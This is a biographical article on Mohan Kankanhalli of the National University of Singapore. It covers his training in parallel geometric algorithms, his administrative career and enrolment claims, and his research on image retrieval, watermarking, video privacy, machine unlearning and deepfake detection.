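# Mohan Kankanhalli: his education, career and AI research at the National University of Singapore

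## What did Mohan Kankanhalli study, and how did he come to work in Singapore?

Mohan Kankanhalli is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), where he has worked since 1990 apart from a short spell in Bangalore. He studied electrical engineering in India and computer engineering in the United States, and came to AI through work on geometry and picture databases. He matters to AI research in Singapore largely because he now directs the university's AI institute and is deputy executive chairman of AI Singapore, the national programme for AI research and talent.

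The National University of Singapore's staff page *Mohan Kankanhalli* lists him as Provost's Chair Professor of Computer Science, a named professorship he has held since January 2016. He has worked longest in multimedia computing, the study of how computers analyse, search, combine and protect images, video, sound and text. He also lists trustworthy AI as a research area, which involves making AI systems reliable, private, fair and resistant to manipulation.

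According to the CV that Kankanhalli keeps on the university's website, he studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, from July 1982 to May 1986 and earned a B.Tech. (Hons). That August he moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, to study computer and systems engineering. He finished an M.S. there in May 1988 and a Ph.D. in October 1990, and was a research assistant in the department for nearly all of that time. The staff page lists the same three degrees and years.

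Kankanhalli wrote all his papers from those years with W. Randolph Franklin, now a professor emeritus. Franklin specializes in fast parallel algorithms for very large geometric datasets, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *W Randolph Franklin* page.

### Finding where lines cross

A computer stores a map as a list of straight edges. To lay a map of roads over a map of pipelines, a program has to find every place where an edge of one crosses an edge of the other. Chip designers and graphics programmers face the same problem. The obvious method is to test every pair of edges, but n edges make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A million edges would need about 500 billion tests, nearly all on edges that are far apart.

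Franklin got around this by using a uniform grid, as he had since his 1978 doctoral thesis. *Uniform Grids* (1989), by Franklin, Narayanaswami and colleagues, with Kankanhalli third of six authors, describes the method. The algorithm lays a square grid of G by G cells over the scene and records every cell that each edge passes through. It sorts these records by cell to produce a short list of edges for each one, then tests each edge only against others on the same list.

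The method finds every crossing, because any crossing lies in some cell and both edges are on that cell's list. Two edges may share several cells, so to avoid recording their crossing more than once, the program discards any crossing that falls outside the cell it is working on. *Geometric computing and uniform grid technique* (1989), another paper Kankanhalli wrote with Akman, Franklin and others, also covers crossings that land exactly on a grid line. Each cell includes its western and southern borders, and the other two belong to the neighbouring cells.

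As a made-up example, a thousand short edges make 499,500 pairs. If a 20 by 20 grid covers them and each edge falls at random into just one of the 400 cells, any given pair has a 1 in 400 chance of sharing a cell. That leaves the program about 1,250 pairs to test.

Real edges cross cell borders, which slightly increases the number of tests. Franklin and colleagues treat this as similar to Buffon's needle, the problem of how often a dropped needle lands across a line between floorboards. They find that an edge touches an average of 1 + (4/π)LG cells, where L is the edge's length as a fraction of the side of the scene. If L is 0.01 in the example, each edge touches about 1.25 cells and the number of tests rises to just under 2,000.

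Akman and colleagues suggest starting with a grid resolution, G, of about 1/L. Each edge then touches only a few cells, so building the lists takes time proportional to n. The tests take time proportional to n²L², and the expected number of crossings grows at the same rate. The total time is therefore proportional to the number of edges plus the number of crossings. This is hard to improve on, since any program must read the edges and write out the crossings.

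That argument assumes edges that fall independently and evenly at random, so that the number in each cell follows a Poisson distribution. (Both papers justify the step by equating the mean of the square with the square of the mean, which is not quite true of a Poisson variable. It is true if one counts ordered pairs of different edges, and pairs are what the program tests, so the slip does no harm.)

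Maps are not random, of course. Roads bunch up in towns, and people had objected that a uniform grid would suit only evenly spaced data. A quadtree, a common alternative, splits crowded squares again and again, while the grid stays the same size everywhere. Franklin and colleagues answered the objection with timings. Their largest map, a set of US Geological Survey overlays of the Chickamauga area, had 116,896 edges and 144,666 crossings, and they ran it on a Sun workstation with one grid after another. Some of the results, in seconds:

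| Grid | Listing cells | Sorting | Testing pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 182.04 | 190.04 |
| 175 × 175 | 5.43 | 4.82 | 36.22 | 46.46 |
| 325 × 325 | 7.37 | 6.18 | 23.60 | 37.15 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 17.72 | 12.93 | 23.05 | 53.70 |
| 2,000 × 2,000 | 31.05 | 22.92 | 29.57 | 83.53 |

A coarse grid wastes time on tests and a very fine one wastes it on bookkeeping, but any grid with 175 to 1,000 cells per side takes at most 50% longer than the best one. At the best setting, the program needed only about twice as many comparisons as there were edges, by the group's count, while the obvious method needed about 6.8 billion. The group also ran the program on a complete chip design with 1.8 million edges and found its 6.9 million crossings in 178 seconds, helped by the chip's edges all being horizontal or vertical.

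The grid method is not guaranteed to be fast. If nearly all the edges fall in one cell, it has to test nearly every pair. Bernard Chazelle and Herbert Edelsbrunner had announced an algorithm in 1988 that finds K crossings among N edges in time proportional to K + N log N for any layout. The grid's timings are good evidence that real maps and chips don't concentrate their edges in this way, though they come from a handful of datasets.

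Franklin and colleagues had a different complaint about the Chazelle and Edelsbrunner algorithm, that it is inherently sequential and so hard to divide among processors. Kankanhalli's part in the work is clearest on this question of parallel processing. His master's thesis, dated April 1988, is titled *The Uniform Grid Technique for Fast Line Intersection on Parallel Machines*, and the 1989 paper cites it for the comparison between one processor and many.

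The grid method is easy to divide among processors because its steps are almost all independent. One processor can list the cells that an edge passes through without data on the other edges, and later it can test the pairs in one cell while another processor tests those in a neighboring cell. The group used a Sequent Balance 21000, which had 16 processors and one shared memory. They divided the edges among the processors, and then the cells.

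Collisions occur when two processors try to add to the same cell's list at once. The group tried four ways of storing the lists. Separate space for every processor in every cell prevented collisions but used a lot of memory. Two versions with linked lists, which grow as needed, were slow because the program had to keep allocating more shared memory. A plain array with locks, which made processors take turns writing, worked best.

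On a map of 62,045 edges, one processor took 273 seconds and fifteen took 28, a speedup of about 10. About a third of the machine's nominal power was therefore lost to overhead. Across all the datasets, the speedup ranged from 8 to 13. It was still increasing at fifteen processors, and the group expected a larger speedup from a bigger machine.

### Hidden surfaces and the doctorate

In *Parallel object-space hidden surface removal* (1990), Franklin and Kankanhalli applied the grid to the harder problem of working out which parts of a scene of flat-faced solids a viewer can see. They presented the result at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference. "Object space" means that the program computes the visible pieces as exact geometry, whereas many graphics programs only decide the colour of each pixel. Engineers who design parts on a computer need that precision.

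The earlier work on crossings is relevant because an edge in the picture can change from visible to hidden only where it crosses another edge. A program can therefore cut the edges at their crossings and keep the visible segments. The grid let processors do this stage in parallel. The program must then join the visible segments into visible regions, which is less straightforward because two processors may try to use the same piece. Franklin and Kankanhalli handled this with conflict detection and back-off, which usually means that a processor that detects a conflict with another stops and tries again later. They got an average speedup of 10 on fifteen processors of the same Sequent machine, about the same as for the simpler crossing problem.

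The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Mohan Kankanhalli* entry gives his doctoral thesis as *Techniques for Parallel Geometric Computations* and his supervisor as Franklin. Its *William Randolph Franklin* entry lists him among Franklin's eighteen doctoral students. The project accepts additions and corrections from the public, so this is weaker evidence than confirmation from Rensselaer. Still, there is little reason to doubt it, because the thesis title closely fits the papers and the two men published so much together.

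### Singapore, Bangalore and back

In October 1990, the month he finished his doctorate, Kankanhalli joined the research staff of the Institute of Systems Science, part of NUS. He stayed until June 1997. He gives no reason in his CV for choosing Singapore.

The Institute had its own research staff and master's students. His publication list shows only one corner of what they did, but it is a fairly applied corner. By 1992 he was writing with colleagues about cleaning up errors in CT scans, and in early 1993 about modelling bone for orthopaedic surgery. This was still geometry, only with medical data in place of maps. A CT scan arrives as a block of tiny cubes, or voxels, each with a density. Several of his papers concern octrees, which store such a block compactly by cutting it into eight and cutting again only where the contents vary. Others improve on marching cubes, a standard method for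 turning the block into a surface of triangles that a computer can draw. (Octrees are just the sort of hierarchical structure that the grid papers had set themselves against. Kankanhalli evidently didn't take that as a rule for life.)

Kankanhalli turned to research on images in 1995. In March he and three co-authors published a paper on matching images by colour, and in November another on indexing images by colour to speed up searches. Both belong to content-based image retrieval, which means finding pictures by their content rather than by typed keywords. He was still publishing on geometry that year, with two papers on drawing surfaces from volume data.

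One paper from that December, which proposes a "spatial algebra" for retrieval, seems to connect the two subjects. How objects are positioned relative to each other is an old question in geometry, and a person might also want to search for pictures by those positions. One co-author, X. Jiang, appears to be the master's student whose thesis that year dealt with computing spatial relations. Every paper on Kankanhalli's list from 1996 until he left the Institute is about retrieving images or testing multimedia databases. In those years he and two colleagues also patented ways to protect digital information from copying.

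In July 1997 he went back to India as an assistant professor of electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. He stayed for a year or slightly less. His CV lists the post as ending in June 1998 and his next one, at NUS, as starting that May. The overlap may reflect a notice period or rounding. He supervised five master's students from Bangalore, some of whom finished after he had left, on subjects such as video players and image watermarking. One of them co-wrote his first listed paper on watermarking, from September 1998.

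He returned to NUS as a senior lecturer in computer science, this time on the teaching faculty. In his first semester he taught a course on multimedia information retrieval, the subject he had learned at the Institute.

Kankanhalli joined the NUS computer science department in 1998, after nearly seven years at the Institute of Systems Science in Singapore, where he moved from geometry to images. The source for this earlier period is his own CVs, long and short, which agree about it. Online sources may give 1998 as the year he joined NUS without mentioning his earlier time in Singapore.

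He became an associate professor in July 2000 and spent the first half of 2004 as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. He was almost certainly promoted to professor in July 2005, the date in his full CV. A shorter version gives January 2005, but also lists him as an associate professor until June of that year. When he was promoted, he had been a vice-dean of the School of Computing for more than three years.

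## What has he run at NUS, and what is his role now?

Kankanhalli held five administrative posts back to back from December 2001 to December 2022. The first was the vice-deanship he held when he became a professor. Most of what follows on the first four posts comes from his own CV, where he presents them as successes.

### From the research office to graduate education

Kankanhalli was vice-dean for research at the School of Computing from December 2001 to June 2007, and ran the office that helps academics win and spend grants. He writes that he turned it into a one-stop service, with application templates and fewer procedures, and made it simpler for new faculty to get start-up money. He also says he helped triple the school's research funding over that period, but he gives no amounts, so this is hard to check.

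In July 2007 he became vice-dean for academic affairs and graduate studies, overseeing graduate education and the whole faculty's pay, promotion and tenure. By his account, the number of PhD students rose from 200 to 400 by the end of 2010, and the school ran research workshops to attract applicants from abroad. The number had fallen to 356 in his figures for his deanship, which ended in 2022.

He moved to the university's central administration in January 2011 as associate provost for graduate education and became vice provost, with the same responsibilities, in January 2014. He was in charge of 75 master's programmes and 20 doctoral programmes across 16 faculties and schools. He set long-term strategy, chaired the Board of Graduate Studies and dealt with the Ministry of Education.

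Kankanhalli puts enrolment in those programmes at 7,000 master's students and 4,000 PhD students. NUS's *Summary of Graduate Student Enrolment 2015/2016* (2015) lists 5,559 master's students and 4,008 doctoral students in September 2015, 288 of them on doctorates taught mainly through courses. His doctoral figure is right for that date, but his master's figure is about a quarter too high. He may have counted differently or used another year.

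His main project as provost was a reform of doctoral education. He says it made the programmes more rigorous, gave students more attention and laid the foundations for the NUS Graduate School. His other large job was to fix a deficit in graduate scholarships. He built a model to simulate their future cost, closed the gap and set money aside against later shocks. The Singapore government gave him a medal in 2015 for his work on graduate education, which is some outside evidence that it went well.

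### Dean of the School of Computing

Kankanhalli became dean in July 2016. A dean at NUS reports to the provost and runs a school, in his case one with two departments, 156 faculty members, 175 research staff and 130 administrative and technical staff. He puts the school's sponsored research at an average of S$45 million a year.

He lists these results for his six and a half years:

- Undergraduate enrolment more than tripled, to 4,937, and master's enrolment quadrupled, to 721.
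- The school hired 49 tenured or tenure-track academics and 29 teaching staff.
- It secured the money for two new buildings.
- It received S$50 million from Sea Group, a Singapore technology company, in March 2021.

The first claim is the easiest to test because NUS publishes student numbers every September. The nearest available count from before his deanship is in NUS's *Summary of Undergraduate Student Enrolment 2014/2015* (2014), and the last from his time as dean is in the *Summary of Undergraduate Student Enrolment 2022/2023* (2022). Both list computer engineering separately, as the school teaches it jointly with the engineering college.

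| Undergraduates | September 2014 | September 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| School of Computing | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2.9 times |
| With computer engineering | 1,998 | 5,385 | 2.7 times |
| School of Computing, first year only | 419 | 1,349 | 3.2 times |

"More than tripled" is true of the first-year class but slightly overstates the growth of the whole school. Kankanhalli's total of 4,937 is 310 above the September 2022 count. Even with that total, the claim is true only if the school had fewer than about 1,650 undergraduates when he took over. That would mean it had hardly grown since 2014, although its intake was already rising. It is fairer to say that enrolment grew to somewhere between two and a half and three times its earlier size.

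Most of this growth happened while he was dean. In March 2018, according to NUS News' *NUS offers more places for computing courses* (2018), the university had about 2,300 undergraduates on six computing courses. That was not many more than in 2014. By 2019 the school and the computer engineering course had 3,498 between them.

His hiring figures come only from his CV. If the school hired 78 academics and ended with 156, it started with at least 78, so the faculty at most doubled. It grew by less if any of the hires replaced people who left. Undergraduate numbers rose faster, so each academic probably had more students to teach at the end of his term than at the start.

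### National demand and the dean's share

Demand for computing places was rising before Kankanhalli became dean. Applications for the school's 450 to 500 undergraduate places had gone up by 28%, according to NUS News' *NUS computer courses enter elite domain* (2016), published four months before he took over. When the university raised its computing places from 732 to almost 900 in 2018, NUS News quoted him attributing the increase to the huge demand for computing graduates, even in fields such as law.

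The government also strongly influences how many students Singapore's universities admit. The Ministry of Education plans degree places every year with the Ministry of Manpower and the economic agencies, according to *MOE's plans to increase AU IDT intake* (2021). The country's universities had 800 places a year for computing and related degrees in 2010 and 3,100 in 2020, 1,200 of them at NUS.

Comparing the intake at NUS with the national intake gives some idea of how much the dean affected its growth. The national intake was 1,250 in 2015, according to The Star's *IT grads set to grow in Singapore* (2019), so it grew about two and a half times in five years. The NUS intake was about 500 in 2015, according to NUS Computing's *Universities ramp up places for computing courses*, so it grew 2.4 times. The two rates are very close, though the figures may not cover exactly the same courses.

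NUS expanded its intake earlier than the others. By 2018 its intake had nearly doubled to 1,000, and its share of the national total had risen from two-fifths in 2015 to almost half. By 2020 its share was back to about two-fifths. Kankanhalli may deserve some credit for the early growth, or NUS may have had more room to expand.

Computing enrolment rose by 68% at NUS from 2019 and by 59% at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) over roughly the same period, according to Magzter's *S'pore unis' computing enrolment surges; stiff competition for jobs*. The School of Computing grew by another 9% in the first year after Kankanhalli left, when NUS counted 5,058 undergraduates.

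Student numbers would probably have risen about as much under a different dean. Kankanhalli had more influence over whether the school could cope with the increase, through its hiring and the money and space it found.

### The Sea gift and the new buildings

Sea owns the online shopping platform Shopee and the games developer Garena. Its S$50 million gift was the largest NUS had ever received from a company, according to NUS Computing's *Sea makes S$50 million gift to advance cutting edge research and education* (2021), and was still the largest five years later, according to Sea (2026). The money supports research and teaching in areas such as AI and data science, and also scholarships, research fellowships, visiting professorships and seed grants.

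Kankanhalli writes that he worked with the university's Development Office to help secure the gift. Sea already had close ties to the school. It had been on the school's Industry Advisory Committee since 2017, the year after he became dean, and it recruited the school's graduates, as NUS (2021) noted. Lawrence Wong, then education minister, said in *Speech by Minister for Education Mr Lawrence Wong at Gift Agreement Signing* (2021) that Sea and the school had also designed a degree for full-time Sea employees. In the same speech, he promised more university places in computing. Sea needed programmers, so it had good reason to give no matter who was dean, though its relationship with the school did grow closer during Kankanhalli's term.

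The two buildings now carry Sea's name. NUS Computing's *NUS boasts bigger, better spaces for AI innovation, education, and impact* (2025) says that the names honour Sea's gift and that the money goes to scholarships, fellowships and grants. Stomp's *NUS Computing expands with new AI degrees, facilities* reported instead that Sea funded the buildings. NUS is more likely to be right about its own finances, and Kankanhalli also lists the construction money separately from the gift.

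The larger building, now called Sea Building, was ready in the second quarter of 2022. Sea Connect followed in the third quarter of 2023, after he had stepped down. He gives their areas as 14,300 and 3,400 square metres, a total of 17,700, while NUS Computing gives 21,570. The NUS Computing figure may include corridors and plant rooms that his leaves out.

He also started several smaller ventures as dean. One was an executive education arm, set up in 2018 to bring in income from a new source, and another was a centre for working with industry. An alumnus gave S$5.5 million in February 2021 for a Centre for Computing for Social Good and Philanthropy. Three new master's programmes came in as well, one of them in AI. (Stomp was still calling the AI degree new in January 2025, so it may have taken a while to get going.)

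Tan Kian Lee, a database researcher and former head of the computer science department, succeeded Kankanhalli as dean on 1 January 2023. NUS News' *New Law and Computing deans appointed at NUS* (2022) credited Kankanhalli's leadership with "unprecedented growth in undergraduate enrolment". Universities tend to praise departing deans, and the national figures suggest that this gives him rather too much credit.

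### Two research centres

Kankanhalli has led research centres alongside his other posts since 2012. The National Research Foundation, the government body that funds much of Singapore's research, paid for the first two.

The Sensor-enhanced Social Media Centre, or SeSaMe, ran from July 2012 to September 2018 on a grant of S$10 million. Its researchers studied how to connect social media to fixed and mobile sensors in the physical world, from collecting and processing the sensor data to sending it over the internet and presenting it to people. Zhejiang University in China was the outside partner. Kankanhalli reports that the centre's evaluation was successful and helped his team win its next grant.

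That grant was S$12 million over five years for the NUS Centre for Research in Privacy Technologies (N-CRiPT), which he has directed since October 2018. The centre's subject is related to his earlier work, because a network of sensors tied to social media collects a great deal of personal data. N-CRiPT studies how to protect such data at every stage, from collection to sharing and use in machine learning. It covers structured data such as tables, as well as images and video.

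The centre has 15 faculty members from three faculties, 13 research staff and 25 graduate students, and another 16 students have graduated. Seven companies have added S$1.98 million, about a sixth of the government grant, so the centre still depends mostly on public money. The original five years would have ended in late 2023. Kankanhalli still listed himself as director in April 2026, but he doesn't mention a second grant from the foundation.

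### The NUS AI Institute

NUS launched its AI institute on 25 March 2024 with Kankanhalli as its first director. He says he conceived it and helped set it up. It is much broader than the two earlier centres because it draws on AI researchers from the whole university.

The NUS AI Institute does basic research on AI methods, applied research, and research into the effects of AI on society. Kankanhalli calls the applied research "AI+X", where X is another field whose specialists work with AI researchers. In *Message from the Director*, he mentions uses including healthcare, finance, logistics, manufacturing and sustainability, and promises work on policy and on reducing the risks of AI. The institute also aims to train researchers, engineers, business leaders and policymakers. This remit is very wide, and these descriptions cover aims more than results.

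NUS is providing the institute with S$20 million over five years, separate from grants for particular research projects. The institute reportedly had S$8 million in grants at its launch. Two years later, in April 2026, Kankanhalli put its ongoing externally funded research at S$51 million. He doesn't name the funders, and he doesn't say how long the projects last, so the annual amount can't be calculated. Some of the S$51 million may not be new, because professors who join a university-wide institute may bring existing grants with them. The total may also include the original S$8 million, so adding the two could count that money twice.

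Liu Bin, the university's deputy president for research and technology, chairs the management board. According to the NUS AI Institute's *Management Board* page, the other members in July 2026 included the deans of computing, engineering, science and medicine. The two members from outside the university were Wee Hyong Tok, who works on AI products at Microsoft, and Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency that helps run AI Singapore. Tulika Mitra, the current dean of computing, took over from Tan in July 2025.

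The four deans on the board link the institute to the faculties whose researchers it needs. The two outside members connect it to industry and government, though a board seat is not a research partnership. In his message as director, Kankanhalli invites universities, companies, government bodies and foundations to collaborate or provide funding.

### AI Singapore

Kankanhalli became deputy executive chairman of AI Singapore in July 2022, during his last six months as dean. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the National Research Foundation back the programme, which dates from 2017. It brings together research institutions, start-ups and larger companies from across the country.

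The programme supports research, helps companies adopt AI and trains people to build it. It has delivered more than 300 AI projects and trained close to 500 Singaporean AI engineers, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026). It also offers a PhD fellowship and develops SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages. These are results of the whole programme, and the ministry's account does not link any particular one to Kankanhalli.

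His job is to help the executive chairman manage the programme. In his CV he adds that "the focus is on Research Talent" from April 2026, which is much more likely to describe his own post than AI Singapore as a whole. NUS Computing now gives his title as Deputy Executive Chairman (Talent), while in July MDDI still described AI Singapore as a programme for research and tools as well as talent. He therefore seems to have a narrower and more clearly defined job than in 2022, and one that suits his long experience with graduate students.

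Soon afterwards, on 30 June 2026, Ho Teck Hua stepped down as the programme's executive chairman, a post he had held since its foundation. Christian Wolfrum replaced him the next day. Wolfrum is deputy president and provost of NTU and was previously vice president for research at ETH Zurich, where he was closely involved in setting up Switzerland's national AI institute. MDDI expects him to strengthen the programme's research and innovation under the country's national AI strategy. The ministry announced no change to Kankanhalli's post.

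Kankanhalli kept both of his jobs when Wolfrum took over. Two weeks later, on 16 July 2026, NUS Computing still listed him as director of the NUS AI Institute and deputy executive chairman of AI Singapore. The institute's website listed him as director on 27 August 2026. In May 2026, NUS listed him as accepting new PhD students.

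## What is his research on media and privacy, and which honours has it brought?

Four learned societies have elected Kankanhalli a fellow for contributions to "multimedia content processing and security", or a close variant of that phrase. Content processing means using a computer to identify what is in a picture, video or recording, so that people can search, summarise or edit it. Security means controlling who copies it and finding out whether anyone has altered it. The phrase fits his work up to about 2010, but since then he has worked increasingly on protecting the people who appear in the data.

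### Searching pictures by colour

Kankanhalli began working on colour searches in 1995. These searches need a compact way to describe an image's colours and a distance measure for comparing two images. *Cluster-Based Color Matching for Image Retrieval* (Kankanhalli, 1996) proposed both.

A pixel's colour is three numbers, which make it a point in three-dimensional space. Most pictures show only a few objects, and each reflects light fairly consistently, so the points form a few clusters. A clustering algorithm finds these clusters, and the program keeps the average colour of each. Kankanhalli (1999) also recorded where each colour lies in the picture and how many pixels have it.

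In a made-up example, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values. Five clusters, each described by three numbers for colour, two for position and one for size, reduce these to 30. Half of one beach photo might be a blue of (80, 140, 220), and another beach photo might have a blue of (90, 150, 210), only 17 units away in a straight line. A forest green of (40, 110, 50) is 177 units from the first blue. A program can pair the nearest clusters, give larger ones more weight and rank the whole collection by total distance.

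Matching pictures by colour alone can pair a sunset with a plate of carrots. In 1998, Kankanhalli and two colleagues combined colour with shape, which helps a little. Neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced such hand-made descriptions. By then, he had moved on to finding songs from a hummed tune, spotting events in football videos and, from about 2010, predicting where people look in a picture.

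### Copy protection and watermarks

His work on security started with two US patents, both with A. Desai Narasimhalu and Weiguo Wang. The first, from May 1995, uses the tiny physical irregularities of a disk as its fingerprint and derives an encryption key from them. A copy on another disk is useless because that disk has different irregularities. The second, from March 1996, covers ways of controlling digital information after the provider has sent it out. (Kankanhalli also lists a Singapore patent from 2021, on managing agricultural resources.)

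Copy protection fails once somebody has an unprotected copy. A digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture, stays with the copy and can show who owns the picture.

In a simplified example, the owner of a 10,000-pixel picture uses a secret key to generate a random pattern with equal numbers of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel. She multiplies the pattern by a strength of 2 and adds it to the picture. Each pixel becomes two levels brighter or darker on a scale of 256, which people rarely notice.

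To test a suspected copy, she multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern and adds up the results. The mark contributes 2 at every pixel, since (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both 1, so it adds 20,000 in total. The picture itself contributes about 0 on average, because its pixels are unrelated to the pattern. But if pixel values typically vary by 50, the total varies by roughly 50 × √10,000, or 5,000.

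A marked picture therefore scores about 20,000 and an unmarked one about 0, each give or take 5,000. With a cut-off of 10,000, the owner would be wrong about 2% of the time in either direction, which is too often to accuse anyone of theft. Using more pixels makes the test much more reliable. With a million pixels, the mark adds 2,000,000, while the random variation is only 50,000. A stronger mark also helps, but people may see it, especially in smooth areas such as sky.

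Kankanhalli addressed this by varying the mark's strength across the picture. In *Content-based Watermarking of Images* (1998), he, K. R. Ramakrishnan and Rajmohan used texture, edges and brightness to estimate how much change each part of an image could hide, then kept the mark below that limit. Suppose half of the 10,000 pixels are sky and half are leaves. A strength of 1 in the sky and 5 in the leaves adds 30,000 to the score, which is six times the random variation instead of four, and the sky changes less than before.

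He and his students extended watermarking to medical-style volume data, text documents, speech and maps. Some of their marks were deliberately visible, like a logo across a photo. Others were reversible, so the owner could recover the exact original, which is useful for medical images. In 2012 he and two colleagues published a way to mark JPEG2000 images that were already compressed and encrypted, so a distributor could add a mark without seeing the picture.

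### Telling compression from tampering

An ordinary digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a picture, but it depends on every bit of the file. It therefore fails as soon as someone saves the photo at lower quality, even if the photo looks the same.

Kankanhalli worked on detecting tampering in pictures with Ee-Chien Chang and three others in *Robust Image Authentication Using Content-based Compression* (2003). They observed that harmless operations such as compression change the whole picture slightly, while tampering usually makes a large change in one place. Their signature is a heavily compressed version of the picture that keeps more detail around its important points. A checker compares the picture with the signature, accepts small differences everywhere and rejects a large local one. The method is more likely to miss an edit far from the important points.

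### From surveillance to privacy

Kankanhalli began publishing on video surveillance in 2003, and for several years his papers were about improving it, for instance by coordinating cameras. His first listed papers on the privacy of surveillance video date from 2010. Mukesh Saini, one of his PhD students, finished a thesis on the subject in 2012.

The usual way to protect people's privacy in video was to blur their faces. In *W3-Privacy* (2014), Saini, Kankanhalli and two colleagues argued that what people do, and when and where they do it, can also identify them. In a made-up office of 500 people, a third-floor camera narrows a blurred figure down to the 40 who work there. If the figure arrives before seven, and only 5% of those 40 do, two candidates remain. If only one of them has a key to the server room and the figure unlocks it, the figure can be identified despite the blur. The group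 modelled how such clues add up across events and cameras, and combined the risk of identification with the sensitivity of what the video shows.

The 2019 paper *Human-imperceptible Privacy Protection Against Machines* proposed a way to protect photos from software that scans them for private details. Zhiqi Shen, Kankanhalli and three others first studied which changes to an image people notice. They then altered images so that a classifier got a sensitive attribute wrong while people saw little difference. The method resembles the 1998 watermarking idea, but the hidden signal is now meant to mislead a machine. This protection may not last, because someone can train a new classifier on altered images.

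### Making a network forget

By then Kankanhalli was directing N-CRiPT, the university's privacy research centre, and a newer problem had come up. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, but a neural network trained on that data may have memorised some of it. The safe remedy is to retrain the network without the data, which takes a lot of computation. Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to remove the data's influence with less computation.

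Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, presented one at the AAAI conference in 2023. Murari Mandal, until recently Kankanhalli's postdoc, was a co-author. Their method has a student network and two teachers. The student starts as a copy of the trained network. The competent teacher is the trained network itself, and the incompetent teacher is a network with random weights that has learned nothing. For each example x, training minimises

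L(x) = (1 − l) × KL(competent ‖ student) + l × KL(incompetent ‖ student),

where l is 1 if the student should forget the example and 0 if it should keep it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The student therefore copies random guesses on the data to forget and the original answers on everything else. Without the competent teacher, the random guesses would damage the rest of its knowledge.

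The group tested this on a collection of small images in 100 classes, which they merged into 20 broader ones such as vehicles and people. They then made a network forget one of the original classes. Its accuracy on the forgotten images was as follows:

| Images to forget | Original network | After unlearning | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 82% | 2% | 3% |
| Mushrooms | 78% | 1% | 4% |
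| Lamps | 77% | 5% | 14% |
| Babies | 93% | 77% | 82% |
| Sea | 97% | 84% | 83% |

The right comparison is with the last column. A network trained without images of babies still classifies most babies as people, because it was trained on images of boys, girls, men and women. Unlearning should preserve that general ability, and here it mostly did. In the rocket test, accuracy on all the other images fell only from 85.8% to 85.1%. The method used one training pass over 30% of the retained data and was about 70 times faster than retraining.

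One result is less convincing than Chundawat and colleagues suggest. They ran an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. Its average probability for the rocket images was 0.98 before unlearning and 0.00 afterwards, which they count as a success, but it was 0.52 for the retrained network. They warn that odd behaviour on forgotten data can reveal that the network was made to forget it, and 0.00 looks odd in that way.

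Later tests also suggest that the method hides some information without removing it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) covers attacks that try to restore forgotten classes. After unlearning with an incompetent teacher, accuracy was zero on eight of the ten classes listed and below 20% on the other two. An existing attack raised it to between 70% and 98% on all ten. The paper's own attack, designed to work without the original training data, was less effective, with accuracy ranging from 0% to 80%. Some of this recovery may come from general features that a network would have even if it had never seen the class.

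In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) tested five unlearning methods, including this one, on tables of data. All five passed the usual tests of a network's answers, but the forgotten records still left small traces in the layer just before the output. For the four methods other than this one, most of the statistically significant results on one test disappeared when Cosma and Finke changed the baseline from a median to a mean. The recovery of whole classes is therefore the more serious problem, at least for a company that wants to tell a customer that the data is gone.

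Kankanhalli has continued this research and lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on unlearning in recommendation systems, language models and networks trained on graphs.

### Deepfakes

His group's 2025 work on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of people, again addresses whether a picture is genuine. A passive detector looks for signs of forgery in any image it receives. It tends to do well on the kinds of fakes in its training data but badly on others, and it may also work better for some groups of people than for others.

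In *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) argued that making a detector fairer between groups can improve its accuracy on new fakes, although researchers had often treated the two goals as a trade-off. Their training method gives more weight to people from less common groups. It also adjusts for differences between groups in the network's internal features, and trains the network to represent two fakes, or two real faces, similarly whatever the person's race or gender. The original detector focused mostly on men's lips and the upper part of women's faces. After the new training, it focused on similar, broader areas for everyone.

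They trained the detector on one collection of faces and tested it on three others. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Guessing would score 50%. The method raised AUC by about three points on each collection, to 66.85%, 91.15% and 84.39%, and reduced the gaps between groups. These were the best results in the comparison, but 66.85% is still poor. The same detector scored 99.26% on the collection it was trained on.

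The causal claim is less well supported than the scores. Cheng and colleagues estimate that greater fairness adds 2.35 points to AUC, after accounting for the mix of people and the type of network. But they made detectors fairer by reweighting the training data, which could improve accuracy directly rather than through fairness. The method also needs race and gender labels for the training images.

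*FractalForensics* (Wang, Liu and Cheng, 2025), with Kankanhalli as corresponding author, marks genuine images in advance with a semi-fragile watermark. The watermark should survive ordinary handling such as compression but break when someone swaps the face, whereas a robust watermark should survive even a deepfake edit. The aim is the same as that of the 2003 signature, but the check is now hidden inside the picture, and a neural network inserts and reads it.

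The program divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into 64 square patches and hides one digit in each. It places the digits along a Hilbert curve, a fractal path that visits every patch. The digits come from an encrypted sequence that the owner can regenerate from a few secret settings. A checker compares the hidden digits with the originals, and patches with wrong digits show where someone has edited the picture.

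After ordinary operations such as JPEG compression, blurring and resizing, the program recovered an average of 99.55% of the digits. After five kinds of face swap, it recovered between 65% and 81%, because the swaps destroyed the marks mainly around the face. After three methods that change a person's expression and pose, it recovered about 10%, the rate expected from random guessing. This difference in recovery rates let Wang and colleagues separate real images from fake ones with an AUC of 99.99%, while four passive detectors averaged between 55% and 67% on the same images.

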